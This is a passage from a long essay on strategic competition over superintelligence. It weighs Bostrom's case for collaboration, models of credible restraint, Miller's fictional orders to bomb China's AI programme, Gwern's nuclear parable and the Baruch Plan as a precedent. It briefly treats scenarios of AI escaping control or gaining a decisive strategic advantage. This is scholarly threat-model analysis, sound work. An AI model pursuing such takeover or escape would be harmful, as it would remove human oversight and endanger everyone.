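He explains in the next paragraph why he moves on so quickly. He thinks that competition between companies or academic teams would cause much less physical destruction but might be almost as bad overall, because most of the expected harm from competition comes from competitors cutting back on precautions. He illustrates this with a mathematical model of the race. Putting carelessness ahead of war is reasonable for someone who thinks a careless project could destroy humanity, but a reader who doubts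 that AI could escape control would rank the two harms differently. He also doesn't show that war is improbable.

### The case for collaboration

Bostrom's remedy for both dangers is collaboration. If projects worked together, they would have less reason to hurry, could spend more on safety and would share ideas about how to control the AI. They would avoid violent conflict, and he expects they would distribute the gains more fairly, because a large collaboration has members with ties to many outsiders and would give up less by sharing than a small one would. If nine-tenths of humanity already belonged, its members would have to give up at most a tenth of their holdings to bring everyone else up to their own level.

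Bostrom has a moral and a prudential argument for sharing the benefits of superintelligence widely. The moral argument is that a superintelligence project puts everybody at risk, including people who never agreed to it, so fairness requires that they all get a share of the benefits. The prudential argument is that people have less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence if they will all benefit equally. Bostrom notes that the observable universe, if it is as empty as it looks, has more than one vacant galaxy for every living person. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies.

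He admits exceptions. Many people care about rank, and no amount of resources can put everyone at the top. Future technology might also let people buy longer lives or greater mental capacity, which would make great wealth worth more than it is now. The exception for rank seems especially serious for states. A government may want resources partly to be stronger than its neighbours, and an equal share would not achieve that.

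Collaboration might also prevent anyone from getting a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom suggests that projects could synchronise their progress so that they all go through takeoff together, or that states could build superintelligence jointly but refuse to let the joint project govern the world. He wants collaboration to start early, while nobody knows who will win and each participant gives up little by promising to share. But governments will not take the matter seriously until superintelligence looks closer, and by then the leading project will know it is ahead.

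A joint project would also need extraordinary security. Participants might take its discoveries home and use them in secret national projects, so Bostrom imagines scientists cut off from the world except for one carefully vetted channel. He says large scientific collaborations such as the International Space Station are poor precedents because countries joined them mainly to share costs.

### Replies in 2014 and 2015

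In October 2014 Paul Christiano, whom Bostrom thanks in the book's acknowledgements, joined a discussion in Grace's reading group about a team with a billion-dollar budget. Another participant had suggested that the team could dominate the world by stealing, without outproducing everyone else. Christiano replied that even if the team's productivity rose 10,000-fold, raising its output to about ten trillion dollars, it would have only a modest fraction of the world total. He added that with a thousandfold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

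Theft would work only if the team was better at it than the rest of the world. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He therefore thought it "significantly more likely" that an economically dominant firm would have its assets confiscated than that it would steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. He thought an advanced AI might have done reasonably well in all-out conflict in 2014, when nobody was prepared for one, but he would have been quite surprised if that were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

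Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. For example, one kind of research might suddenly become so much more valuable that a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources ended up with 90 per cent. He thought this was not too likely, and that clearer communication and better decisions would make it even less likely. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

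In his argument, the people who would confiscate a firm's assets are presumably its own government, which can use police and courts. A foreign government would have to use theft, sabotage or an army. The preparedness that makes domination less likely also means that rivals have seen the danger and may act on it. Delaney writes that China may be caught unawares if takeoff is too fast, and that the United States may never get a decisive advantage if it is too slow. A takeoff lasting months or years probably gives China time to notice and respond, and this is roughly the middle range in which Bostrom thought a single winner was possible but not assured.

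Miles Brundage criticised the book's assumptions about speed in comments that the reading group published in March 2015 under the title *Superintelligence 28*. He wrote that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on recalcitrance being low, and that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if building AI is "a long and incremental slog". He accepted that recalcitrance might well be low but wanted proposals for the other case too. He also thought the model of the race was too simple, since careful firms might win customers and safety work might sometimes make AI more useful.

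A member of the group replied that most of the value lies in preparing for cases where people's incentives are bad, because the other cases will go well without preparation. This is a good argument about where to spend effort, but it does not show that bad incentives are likely, which a government would want to know before using force.

*Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage's review of the book, collected several reasons to doubt that one project would race ahead. The economist Robin Hanson thought that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outpace the world. Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it advance faster, which weakens the link between effort and growth in Bostrom's equation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing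 complexity might stall progress in AI. Brundage did not think these arguments settled the matter. Bostrom had granted that a slow takeoff was possible, though he thought it less likely than a fast or medium one.

Brundage also found the chapters on strategy short on specifics. For instance, Bostrom recommends that competitors invest in one another so that each has a stake in the others' success, but he does not say how anyone could bring this about in a competitive market. His remarks on conflict could be criticized in the same way, since he gives governments a reason to collaborate but little advice on what to do if a rival refuses.

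### Whether a promise of restraint would prevent an attack

On page 250 Bostrom suggests that a project whose sponsors credibly committed themselves to sharing the gains would attract "more supporters and fewer enemies". An episode he recounts in chapter 5 shows how hard it could be to make such a commitment credible. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the technology for his planned missile defence system with the Soviet Union. Whether or not Reagan was sincere, Mikhail Gorbachev took the offer for a trick, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

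Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure its rivals, and they try to work out what would make its assurances believable. The United States could convince rivals that it does not want to dominate them. It could also arrange matters so that dominating them would leave it worse off or would be impossible. It would do this out of self-interest, because a preventive war with a strong rival would do great harm even to a likely winner.

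They illustrate the difficulty with a simple game. A leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Each side loses *c* in a war, and a rival that holds back and is then dominated loses a larger amount, *V*.

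If the leader makes a public promise, the rival can safely hold back as long as the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary damage to a country's reputation is nearly that large, because a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need anyone's good opinion, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Spending money to demonstrate goodwill does not help, because an aggressive leader gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the same amount and wait.

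Intentions may also change. Governments are replaced, and the prospect of overwhelming power might corrupt a restrained one. If the rival thinks there is a probability *p* that the leader will turn aggressive and exploit its advantage, it will hold back only if

*p* ≤ *c* ÷ *V*

If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a more than one-in-ten chance of it makes attacking the better choice. The calculation assumes that a leader whose aims had changed would break its promise, so it applies where the penalty for doing so is too small to stop an aggressive government.

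Patell and Guest propose several modest near-term measures that the United States could combine. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI systems should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and the government could appoint officials with records of restraint. Some of these steps are risky, since rivals might infer from new rules for AI-derived weapons that such weapons are coming.

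Patell and Guest present their stronger proposals as speculative. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It might also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. A rival would have to be confident that nobody had removed the constraints and that there was no hidden arsenal without them. Guarantees about the AI systems would face a similar problem, because a harmless system might help to build a dangerous successor. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they find it far from obvious that it should.

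Patell and Guest acknowledge that restraint would probably not completely reassure rivals who were sure both that the United States was about to get a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it against them. Restraint has a better chance with rivals who doubt one of these things. They do not claim that restraint is the best option, and they leave comparing it with other strategies, such as keeping the powers' AI capabilities in balance, to later research.

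Delaney is more sceptical. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards, when international pressure would no longer work, though he grants that commitments could help on the margin. He puts the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence at about 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will set the American programme back by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Together these give the whole sequence a probability of about 25 per cent. This is not the probability of war, because the Chinese action might be a cyberattack and the final step assumes that Washington avoids a wider conflict.

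Delaney lists reassurance, hardening data centres and promising severe retaliation as policies for people who would rather see the United States race ahead than let threats of sabotage slow it down. These policies may work against each other. A rival that watched the United States move its data centres underground would have reason to think its chance to attack was running out, and would have to weigh that against whatever Washington had promised.

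## Imagined decisions to attack in books and forum posts

Bostrom wrote a few sentences about attacking a rival's project. Two years earlier, the fifth chapter of the economist Miller's *Singularity Rising* (2012) had included short speeches in which a US president tells the generals what to do about China's AI programme. In one, the president orders the bombing of Chinese research sites, and in another, a strike with a thousand hydrogen bombs.

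Miller starts from the claim that an obedient "ultra-AI" would give a country control of everything. It would be far more useful to an army than atomic weapons, and its owner could immediately shut down other countries' AI programmes. Rivals who know this might develop AI as fast as they could, even if they understood that haste could produce a machine that destroys the world. They might fail to reach an agreement even when they badly wanted one, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated.

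### Three orders to the generals

Miller's Scenario 2 contains no attack. The Chinese programme consists of twenty software engineers, so the president doubts the CIA can infiltrate it, and the American programme is small enough to keep Chinese spies out. The president has considered letting each side watch the other's work, but each would build a fake programme for the other to watch and continue the real one in secret. The generals must simply proceed quickly.

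In Scenario 4 the Chinese are on course to finish a few months before the Americans, and their project is large enough that American spies have found it. The president tells the generals to bomb the sites at once. The generals worry about retaliation, so the president plans to tell China that hitting back would not stop the American developers, who work in submarines it cannot detect. The president also plans to say that the United States will treat China extremely well after the Singularity if it does not retaliate.

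This is a preventive attack by the side that is behind. A later forum essay, *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, argues more generally that if one party will soon trivially outmatch the rest of the world, there may be no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in keeping.

The weakest part of the plan is the promise that Miller's president makes in the hope of avoiding a wider war. China would have to trust a government that had just bombed it and would soon be strong enough to break the promise without consequences. China's leaders might also retaliate for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as deterring another attack or staying in office.

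In Scenario 5, the Chinese are about to activate a "seed AI", one able to improve itself. The American AI team believes this AI has a 20 per cent chance of wiping out mankind. The president has telephoned the Chinese premier and urged him to slow down, but the premier denied having a programme and probably thinks the call was a trick to help the Americans win. The president admits to the generals that such a trick would have been acceptable even if the Chinese AI were as safe as the American one.

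American spies cannot find the Chinese team, and the president concludes that the only measure with a high chance of stopping the team is to kill almost everyone in China. China will certainly reply with biological weapons and hundreds of hydrogen bombs. The fallout and pathogens will eventually kill everyone else unless something stops them, and the president is counting on an American ultra-AI to do so. Its developers, safe in submarines and underground bases, have a 90 per cent chance of building it within fifteen years. It could clean up the planet, alter people so that they could live with the contamination, or move them to Mars.

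The president justifies the war entirely on safety grounds. With China gone, the American team could spend ten years making its AI safe instead of switching it on within a year. The attack uses a thousand hydrogen bombs, but it is not a disarming strike, because the president expects China's nuclear forces to survive and retaliate in full.

### The arithmetic of the thousand bombs

Miller does not multiply these numbers together, so the calculation below is not his. It needs one figure that he leaves out, the chance that the American AI would be safe. The president says only that a decade of unhurried work would make this chance extremely high, and it is assumed here to be 95 per cent.

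Without a war, humanity survives as long as the Chinese AI is safe, which has a probability of 80 per cent. After a war, humanity survives only if the American AI arrives in time and is safe, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. On these figures, the war improves humanity's chance of survival by 5.5 percentage points.

Let *r* be the risk that the rival's AI kills everyone, *p* the chance that one's own AI arrives in time, and *s* the chance that it is safe. War gives better odds of survival only if

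*p* × *s* > 1 − *r*

With the president's figures, *s* has to be above 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or about 89 per cent, so a president who thought the American AI 85 per cent safe could not justify attacking China.

The result is just as sensitive to the estimate of the Chinese risk. If the American AI is 95 per cent safe, the case for war disappears once the risk from the Chinese one falls to 14.5 per cent. At 10 per cent or below, war would not be justified even if the American AI were perfectly safe, because there is a 10 per cent chance that it is never built. The 20 per cent estimate comes from the Chinese team's competitors, who rely on what the CIA has told them about a programme it cannot find. It is hard to believe that anyone could tell a 14 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one on such evidence.

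The speech also doesn't mention that the Americans could tell the Chinese how to make an AI safe, if they know how. The war's margin is narrow enough that cutting the Chinese risk from 20 per cent to 14 would do slightly more for human survival. The premier has good reason to disbelieve a warning from a competitor, but his engineers could test a safety technique themselves.

The president also concedes that the bombs might not work. If they fail one time in five, and the surviving Chinese engineers are desperate enough to rush out an AI with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance of survival after a war is 0.8 × 85.5 per cent plus 0.2 × 50 per cent, or 78.4 per cent. That is lower than the chance of survival from doing nothing.

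These figures cover only whether humanity survives, and counting deaths among people already alive gives a different answer. About seven billion people were alive in 2012, so a 20 per cent risk of extinction amounts to 1.4 billion expected deaths. In the war, more than a billion people die at once and the other six billion then face a 14.5 per cent chance of extinction, which makes about 1.9 billion expected deaths. Even a perfectly safe American AI would only reduce that total to 1.6 billion.

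The president's case for war therefore depends on giving enormous weight to the "trillions and trillions" of people who might live in the future. Readers who give those people less weight, or who think it wrong to kill a billion people for a small improvement in the odds, will reject the order even if they accept all of the president's probabilities. The president seems uneasy, and ends by remarking that physicists have not ruled out time travel, so the AI might save the victims.

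### Premises that have to hold together

Both attacks depend on a very fast intelligence explosion, because a lead of a few months is worth a war only if it would be decisive. In his 2012 review *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Hanson doubted that it would be. He noted that Miller considers only a single ultra-AI that goes from human level to overwhelming power in weeks, days or even hours, and never an economy with many AIs.

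Miller gave three reasons for expecting such speed. Self-reproducing factories built with nanotechnology might double in number every hour. On a scale of all possible minds, a chimpanzee is not far below the mathematician John von Neumann, so a small step on that scale can matter a great deal. An AI could also use materials and structures that evolution could never reach. Hanson did not see how any of this would let one human-level AI become, within weeks, more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

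Miller's book includes Hanson's objection, which draws on the James Bond films where villains develop new superweapons on private islands. Hanson finds this silly because a few henchmen could not out-invent every arms maker in the world. Miller accepts that an AI only slightly smarter than von Neumann would have no chance in such a contest, but he thinks a sufficiently smart one could win. The president in his scenario never says which kind of AI the Chinese are about to switch on.

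The president is also very well informed. In Scenario 4 the spies know which side will finish first and by how much, and in Scenario 5 they know that the Chinese AI is nearly ready but not where it is. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that people too readily assume great powers will see a rival approaching the critical threshold. The Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised the United States in 1957, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models more recently. A real president would more likely hear that the Chinese might be ahead, with the intelligence agencies disagreeing about how far.

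Putting the project in submarines makes sense if AGI needs only a handful of clever programmers, as many people believed in 2012. A project that needs enormous data centres would not fit in a submarine, and hundreds of hydrogen bombs would destroy the power stations and chip factories it depends on. In that case, the estimated 90 per cent chance of finishing within fifteen years is far too high, and if *p* falls below 80 per cent, war is the worse choice however safe the American AI would be.

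Miller's opening claim, that the first country with an obedient ultra-AI could immediately end its rivals' programmes, is doubtful too if the rivals have nuclear weapons. In a podcast summary by Luisa Rodriguez, two guests point out that nobody can test a first strike or a malicious software attack on the real target, so a government could hardly be certain of success. They suggest that even a 95 per cent effective strike would not change the stakes, since a country with 300 warheads would still have fifteen. If they are right, a state that is behind has less to fear from losing the race, and so less reason to start the war in Scenario 4.

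### What an imagined decision can show

Miller's speeches show that a leader with certain beliefs about AI could order a catastrophic war without being mad, cruel or stupid. The president in Scenario 5 wants humanity to survive. The speeches are a useful warning about a style of reasoning, common at the time among people who worried about AI, in which the size of the future outweighs nearly everything in the present. They also make the premises explicit enough to test.

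These imagined decisions cannot show how likely a government is to order such an attack. Miller chose his premises so that each one rules out another alternative to attacking. The premier will not listen, the spies cannot find the site, and the president cannot threaten war to make China stop, because the Chinese would then move their team out of reach. This last premise fits poorly with the rest of the story, because the telephone call had already told the Chinese that the Americans were watching. If a government had a 70 per cent chance of holding each of six such beliefs, independently, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of holding them all. The probability of war could still be higher, because a government might also attack for simpler and worse reasons, such as panic or a false report.

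A reader can also wrongly take a good argument for an attack as evidence that the attack will happen. Delaney complains about a similar confusion in the recent debate over deterrence by sabotage, where people confuse the claim that threats from rivals will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone with the claim that everyone would be safer if they did. Miller's speeches give reasons why a president might think an attack was right. They are evidence of what presidents will do only if real presidents reason like Miller's imagined ones, who multiply probabilities of extinction before deciding to kill a billion people.

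Miller argues that private firms will supply too little protection against the end of the world because the benefit goes to everyone. The same reasoning gives another reason to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AGI project on safety grounds. The attacker would suffer the retaliation, while all the other countries would share the benefit of being safe from the AI, so each government that believed in the danger would prefer another to act.

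### Gwern's ultimatum

Forum writers also borrowed cases from history with known outcomes. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, which the pseudonymous Gwern posted on the forum LessWrong in 2014, appears to be set seventy years in the future. Scientists in a rich country called Nacirema have built an astonishing new technology with military money. The government rushes a prototype into use in a poor foreign country, killing hundreds of thousands of people. A large authoritarian rival in the East will want the technology too, and experts expect that copying it will take at least ten years.

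One of the scientists, a genius with impeccable credentials, proposes an ultimatum. The rival must submit to inspections that prove it is not developing the technology, or Nacirema will destroy it. Others would rather let the researchers regulate themselves, set up a UN agency, sign treaties, share the technology with all the major countries, or give it up. The politicians do little. The public is tired of war, and nobody stands to profit from a plan against an abstract future danger. The rival develops the technology in half the predicted time, and the arms race begins.

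Gwern then reveals that the story took place seventy years ago. Nacirema is America, the technology is nuclear fission and the genius is von Neumann. Both von Neumann and Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union in those years.

In the parable, Nacirema is ahead and threatens another country to stop it from catching up. If Nacirema had carried out the threat, it would have fought a preventive war with a weapon it had already used. Miller's president in Scenario 4 is behind and has no comparable weapon, so the parable is of little help in predicting how a state losing an AGI race would behave.

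The case does bear on whether governments act early against this kind of danger. Gwern presents it as close to ideal, because the weapon had proved its power in front of the whole world, the warning came from someone nobody could dismiss, and there were years in which to act. If a government would not attack then, it seems less likely to attack over a computer program whose dangers are still theoretical. Gwern was lamenting this passivity, but it is mildly reassuring to anyone who fears a preventive war over AGI. It is only one case, though, and a government that thinks it has ten weeks rather than ten years cannot put off such a terrible decision.

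Readers of the post disagreed about whether the ultimatum would have been wise. One argued that it amounted to taking over the world, because the United States would forever have needed inspectors in every research institute, flights over every possible reactor site, and the will to destroy anyone who resisted, including allies. A reply pointed out that bomb-makers need uranium ore, special equipment and huge amounts of electricity, so inspectors could watch a few bottlenecks instead. An ultimatum over AI would need similar bottlenecks, and advanced chips are the obvious candidate.

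Readers also disagreed about whether Stalin would have given in. One thought he would, because the Americans could have threatened to kill him personally and he cared mostly about himself. Another brought up Saddam Hussein, who lost power after defying a similar demand for inspections. Gwern answered that Saddam had good reason to think the Americans were bluffing, since they needed him as a counterweight to Iran, whereas Stalin would have had no such reason. The second reader still disagreed, arguing that a country that gives in to one ultimatum invites the next and that inspectors are also spies, so testing a threat can be sensible even when it is real.

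The critic's point seems strong for AI as well. A threat works better when the target can safely comply than when it must expose everything it has. A Chinese government that opened its laboratories to American inspectors would be handing over its research in the middle of a race. Miller's president avoids ultimatums, reasoning that a warned enemy will hide, while Gwern's genius relies on one. Which approach is right depends largely on whether the rival can hide.

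### A war over whether to build at all

Hugo de Garis, whose job was building artificial brains, predicted a war between people who want godlike machines and people who do not. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised a *Wired* interview in which de Garis already described both camps. By 2001, when he was running a brain-building group at Utah State University, de Garis had a second draft of his book *The Artilect War*, which came out in 2005.

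De Garis expected "artilects", or artificial intellects, to reach trillions of trillions of times the human mental level. "Cosmists" want to build them, while "Terrans" will fight to prevent it because they refuse to accept the risk that artilects will exterminate humanity. A third camp wants to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and in Singularity Weblog's summary of the prediction, the Terrans go to war against them too. De Garis predicted that the war would come in the second half of this century and might kill billions of people.

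The Terrans attack because they fear extinction. They have no competing AI project to protect, so safety is more purely their motive than it is for Miller's attackers. The two camps would presumably live in the same countries, so it is unclear what nuclear deterrence could do, and de Garis's war might look more like a civil war than a Chinese strike on an American data centre.

In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis wrote that he could see "no way out of a gigadeath artilect war, so relentless is the logic". His argument doesn't establish that such a war is inevitable. He shows that people could disagree passionately about artilects, and that economic and military pressure will push governments to build them. But people disagree passionately about many things without killing billions over them, and he needs to explain how the Terrans would get control of an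 army. He also misjudged scale, expecting the world to spend hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brain-based computing within ten to twenty years, which is more than the whole world economy produces.

The Terran position now has serious advocates, though they want governments to carry it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the nuclear powers should watch AI research closely and make clear that they would strike any country building superintelligence. The reviewer in The Spectator's *The end is nigh* thought this plan had a huge chance of starting a thermonuclear war that would wipe out humanity before AI could. He doubted that the powers would trust one another to keep to it, and asked whether China would really accept an American attack on North Korea. The objection is fair, but it is weaker for someone who shares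 Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everybody. If *r* is close to 1 in the formula above, almost any chance of surviving a war is an improvement.

### West Point and the worry about publicity

The only report of what military people thought about these questions is in Chalmers (2010), which describes an exchange at West Point where the consensus was that Washington would not hold back AI at home. Chalmers explained that, from Washington's standpoint, an American AI beyond the human level would be risky but a Chinese one would be far riskier, so one might expect an arms race once people grasped the consequences.

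Miller's president ranks the dangers in the same order and then bombs China, an option the West Point group does not seem to have considered. The group's consensus that the government would not side with the Terrans does count against de Garis. But this was an informal conversation, reported in a few lines, with no record of how many people spoke or how seriously they took the premise.

A friend prompted Tomasik's worry about publicity by pointing out that an earlier race would leave less time for safety work. Tomasik had two private conversations before posting, but a reader still asked whether he had really just published an idea when the main open question was whether to publish it.

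In the later version of his essay, Tomasik mentioned the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom and two colleagues described. If many people each decide alone whether to release something dangerous, the one who most underestimates the danger will release it, even if nearly everyone else would have kept quiet. One way around this was to encourage international cooperation without explaining why, which would be easy because there are plenty of other reasons to want cooperation.

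His gut feeling was that open discussion was not too risky. Superpowerful AI was already familiar from films, and governments cannot design inspections for a technology they do not understand. Experts on other arms races rarely worry about discussing them in public, though he admitted that he would not hear from those who do. He also thought a concrete picture of a race made a better case for global governance than a general appeal for world peace.

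Tomasik's best argument was about timing. Governments that think about the problem decades in advance have time to negotiate and little reason to panic, because a country that delays its research for a while does not fall far behind. This applies to preventive war at least as well as to racing. A government that first hears of a decisive advantage when its rival is a few months from getting one is in the position of Miller's president. But Tomasik relied on most AI research being public and strong AI seeming far away. Strong AI now seems closer, and the leading companies keep much of their best work secret.

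The subject is no longer confined to forums. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, explores how a conflict driven by AGI might become a "phantasmal war", in which the loss of social cohesion and of a shared sense of reality does far more damage than bombs and bullets. Unlike Miller's speeches, in which AGI is the target, the article treats it as the weapon.

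## The nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan as precedents

Gwern's parable retells the history of the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The American government knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb. Some famous people wanted the government to threaten war or go to war while it still had the advantage, but it did neither and offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, on terms that the Soviet Union refused. Writers on AI strategy have used this episode to predict what the owner of a decisive technology would do and to judge whether a treaty could prevent a race.

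### What Baruch changed

After the war, American officials disagreed about what to do with the nuclear monopoly. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, believed that nobody could keep the science secret for long, and that negotiating with the Soviet Union while conspicuously keeping the bomb would only drive it to build one. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, thought the United States had earned its monopoly honestly and that the Soviets respected only power. President Truman wavered between the two positions. After Stimson resigned in September 1945, Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, argued for Stimson's approach.

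In January 1946 Acheson became chairman of a committee on atomic energy and recruited a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was one of the consultants and wrote most of their report. The State Department published it on 28 March.

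The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argues that if every country mined its own uranium and ran its own plants, a civilian programme would look much like a military one until very late, and inspectors would probably miss the difference. The report therefore proposes an Atomic Development Authority that would own all fissile material, from the mine onward, and release small amounts to countries for peaceful use. Cheating would be easier to recognise because only the Authority could mine uranium, so an inspector who found a national mine would not have to work out what it was for. The report also proposes spreading the Authority's plants over many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its own soil would know that its rivals could do the same.

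According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the report, enforcement would have relied on transparency and cooperative security measures instead of immediate punishment, so the scheme depended on American and Soviet cooperation. The United States would have given up its monopoly and told the Soviet Union what it knew.

Truman accepted the report in general but chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present it to the United Nations. Baruch introduced the plan on 14 June 1946, telling the UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members were there to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005), in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the plan revolutionary. The plan was harsher than the report. Baruch wanted definite penalties for violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto. He asked for unrestricted inspection inside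 the Soviet Union, while the United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied that the controls worked.

Neither Acheson nor Lilienthal agreed with these changes. The New York Review of Books reported that Acheson wrote in his memoirs that Baruch's provisions were "almost certain to wreck any possibility of Russian acceptance". He thought Moscow would see them as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance supporting an American threat of war.

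The Soviet Union declined to endorse the Baruch Plan in December 1946. It knew that the United States and its friends could outvote it in the United Nations, and it wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone discussed controls and inspections. According to a summary in Time, it also objected that inspection was incompatible with national security. Talks continued until 1948 while both countries worked on bombs. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and in 1957 the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began applying partial measures against the spread of nuclear weapons.

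Some historians, including Melvyn Leffler and David Painter, have questioned whether Washington really wanted cooperation. Military History Online also denies that the Baruch Plan was altruistic, because its makers assumed that the American monopoly would last five years at most. But a government that expects to lose its monopoly can sincerely offer to give it up and still demand a lot in return, so sincerity alone would not have made the offer acceptable.

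### Who gives up what first

The dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first would have been hard to settle even with goodwill on both sides, because whichever side moved first would have been worse off if the other stopped halfway. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. If the talks had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned where the Soviet mines and laboratories were. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to destroy its arsenal while a secret Soviet project might have been close to success.

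The Soviet objection to inspection deserves more sympathy than it usually gets, because a list of atomic sites would also show an attacker where to strike. A working inspection scheme removes the reason for a preventive attack, but makes the attack easier if it breaks down. An AI agreement in which governments declare their largest data centres would carry a similar but smaller risk, because satellites can find such buildings anyway.

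Later writers give different reasons for the Baruch Plan's failure. *Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when humanity would gain. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligence, emphasises how hard it is to reach agreements with dictatorships, and adds that even the best people negotiating in the best faith can achieve nothing. Stalin's wish for a bomb probably mattered more than any detail of the veto. But Acheson, an American who wanted an agreement, thought Baruch's terms were hopeless, so the plan's failure is only weak evidence that no terms could have worked.

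### Russell's threat and von Neumann's remark

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later led the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, had been hopeful about the Baruch Plan. On 20 November 1948, he gave a speech at Westminster School in London that shocked some listeners, who thought he was justifying a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. He had expressed similar views earlier that year in a letter to Walter Marseille.

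Accounts differ on exactly what Russell recommended. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, reads him as proposing to use the bomb only as diplomatic leverage, threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan. Nigel Lawson, a future British chancellor who was in the audience, said that Russell had quite clearly advocated a first strike. The physicist Hermann Bondi, who knew Russell at Trinity College, Cambridge, also remembered him holding that view.

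In the early 1950s Russell denied having supported preventive war. In a 1959 BBC interview he admitted it, and explained that a person who threatens war must be prepared to have the bluff called. This reduces the disagreement between Griffin and Lawson a good deal. Russell hoped that the Soviet Union would give in, and he seems to have accepted that the United States would have to fight if it did not.

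By 1961 Russell's view of the Soviet refusal had softened. In *Has Man a Future?* he praised the generosity of the American offer but wrote that Stalin's Russia was suspicious of the West "not without reason". Soviet newspapers had treated his proposal as proof of Western hostility, and *Izvestia* called him an "English Fascist Malthusian Philosopher". Their reaction is slight evidence that a government may see an ultimatum as hostile even when its author regards it as a route to peace.

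The evidence about John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, is thinner. People usually cite a remark from his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, to the effect that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. That is a call for an attack without first offering inspections, so the genius in Gwern's parable, who wants inspections backed by a threat, resembles Russell more than von Neumann. The remark is not enough to tell whether von Neumann would have given the order if the decision had been his.

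*Superintelligent takeover*, an article in the magazine Dialogue Review based on the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes Russell as "at times" a supporter of preventive nuclear war and von Neumann as another prominent advocate. It also says Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan because the West could outvote the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies, although the Warsaw Pact was not founded until 1955.

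### What Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong took from it

Bostrom described two ways in which the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton. It could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike, carried out the threat if necessary, and then destroyed any new nuclear programme. Or it could have negotiated a world government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons. Russell and von Neumann supported versions of the first course, and Baruch's plan resembled the second. Bostrom treated American restraint as a precedent, but a weak one for how a power with superintelligence would act.

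Bostrom saw the collapse of the Baruch Plan as a failure of trust, because Stalin expected the West to control any body the UN set up. Shulman and Armstrong put more weight on the technology, since they expected an AI monopoly to be far easier to keep than the nuclear one.

A rough sum shows where the savings would come from. Suppose the leader is *L* ahead of its rival, needs to stay alone for a time *T*, and can set the rival back by *d* with each attack. The number of attacks it needs is about

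*n* = (*T* − *L*) ÷ *d*

The Soviet Union needed four years to build its bomb. If each American attack had sent it back to the beginning, the initial American lead (*L*) and the delay from each attack (*d*) would both have been four years, and a forty-year monopoly would have required nine attacks. The alternative was to conquer and occupy the country. If an AI leader had a six-month lead and needed a year alone before its system was far beyond anyone's reach, one attack that delayed the rival by six months would be enough. That attack might be a cyberattack.

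The atomic bomb did not help its owner invent the next weapon very quickly, so an American government that wanted to remain the only nuclear power would have had to keep attacking rivals indefinitely. The owner of a self-improving AI might expect to be able to stop at some point, so American restraint in the 1940s is a poor guide to what it would do. But if the intelligence explosion is slow, the wait until that point (*T*) grows, and the leader is in the same position as the United States in 1946.

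### Whether the United States could have won

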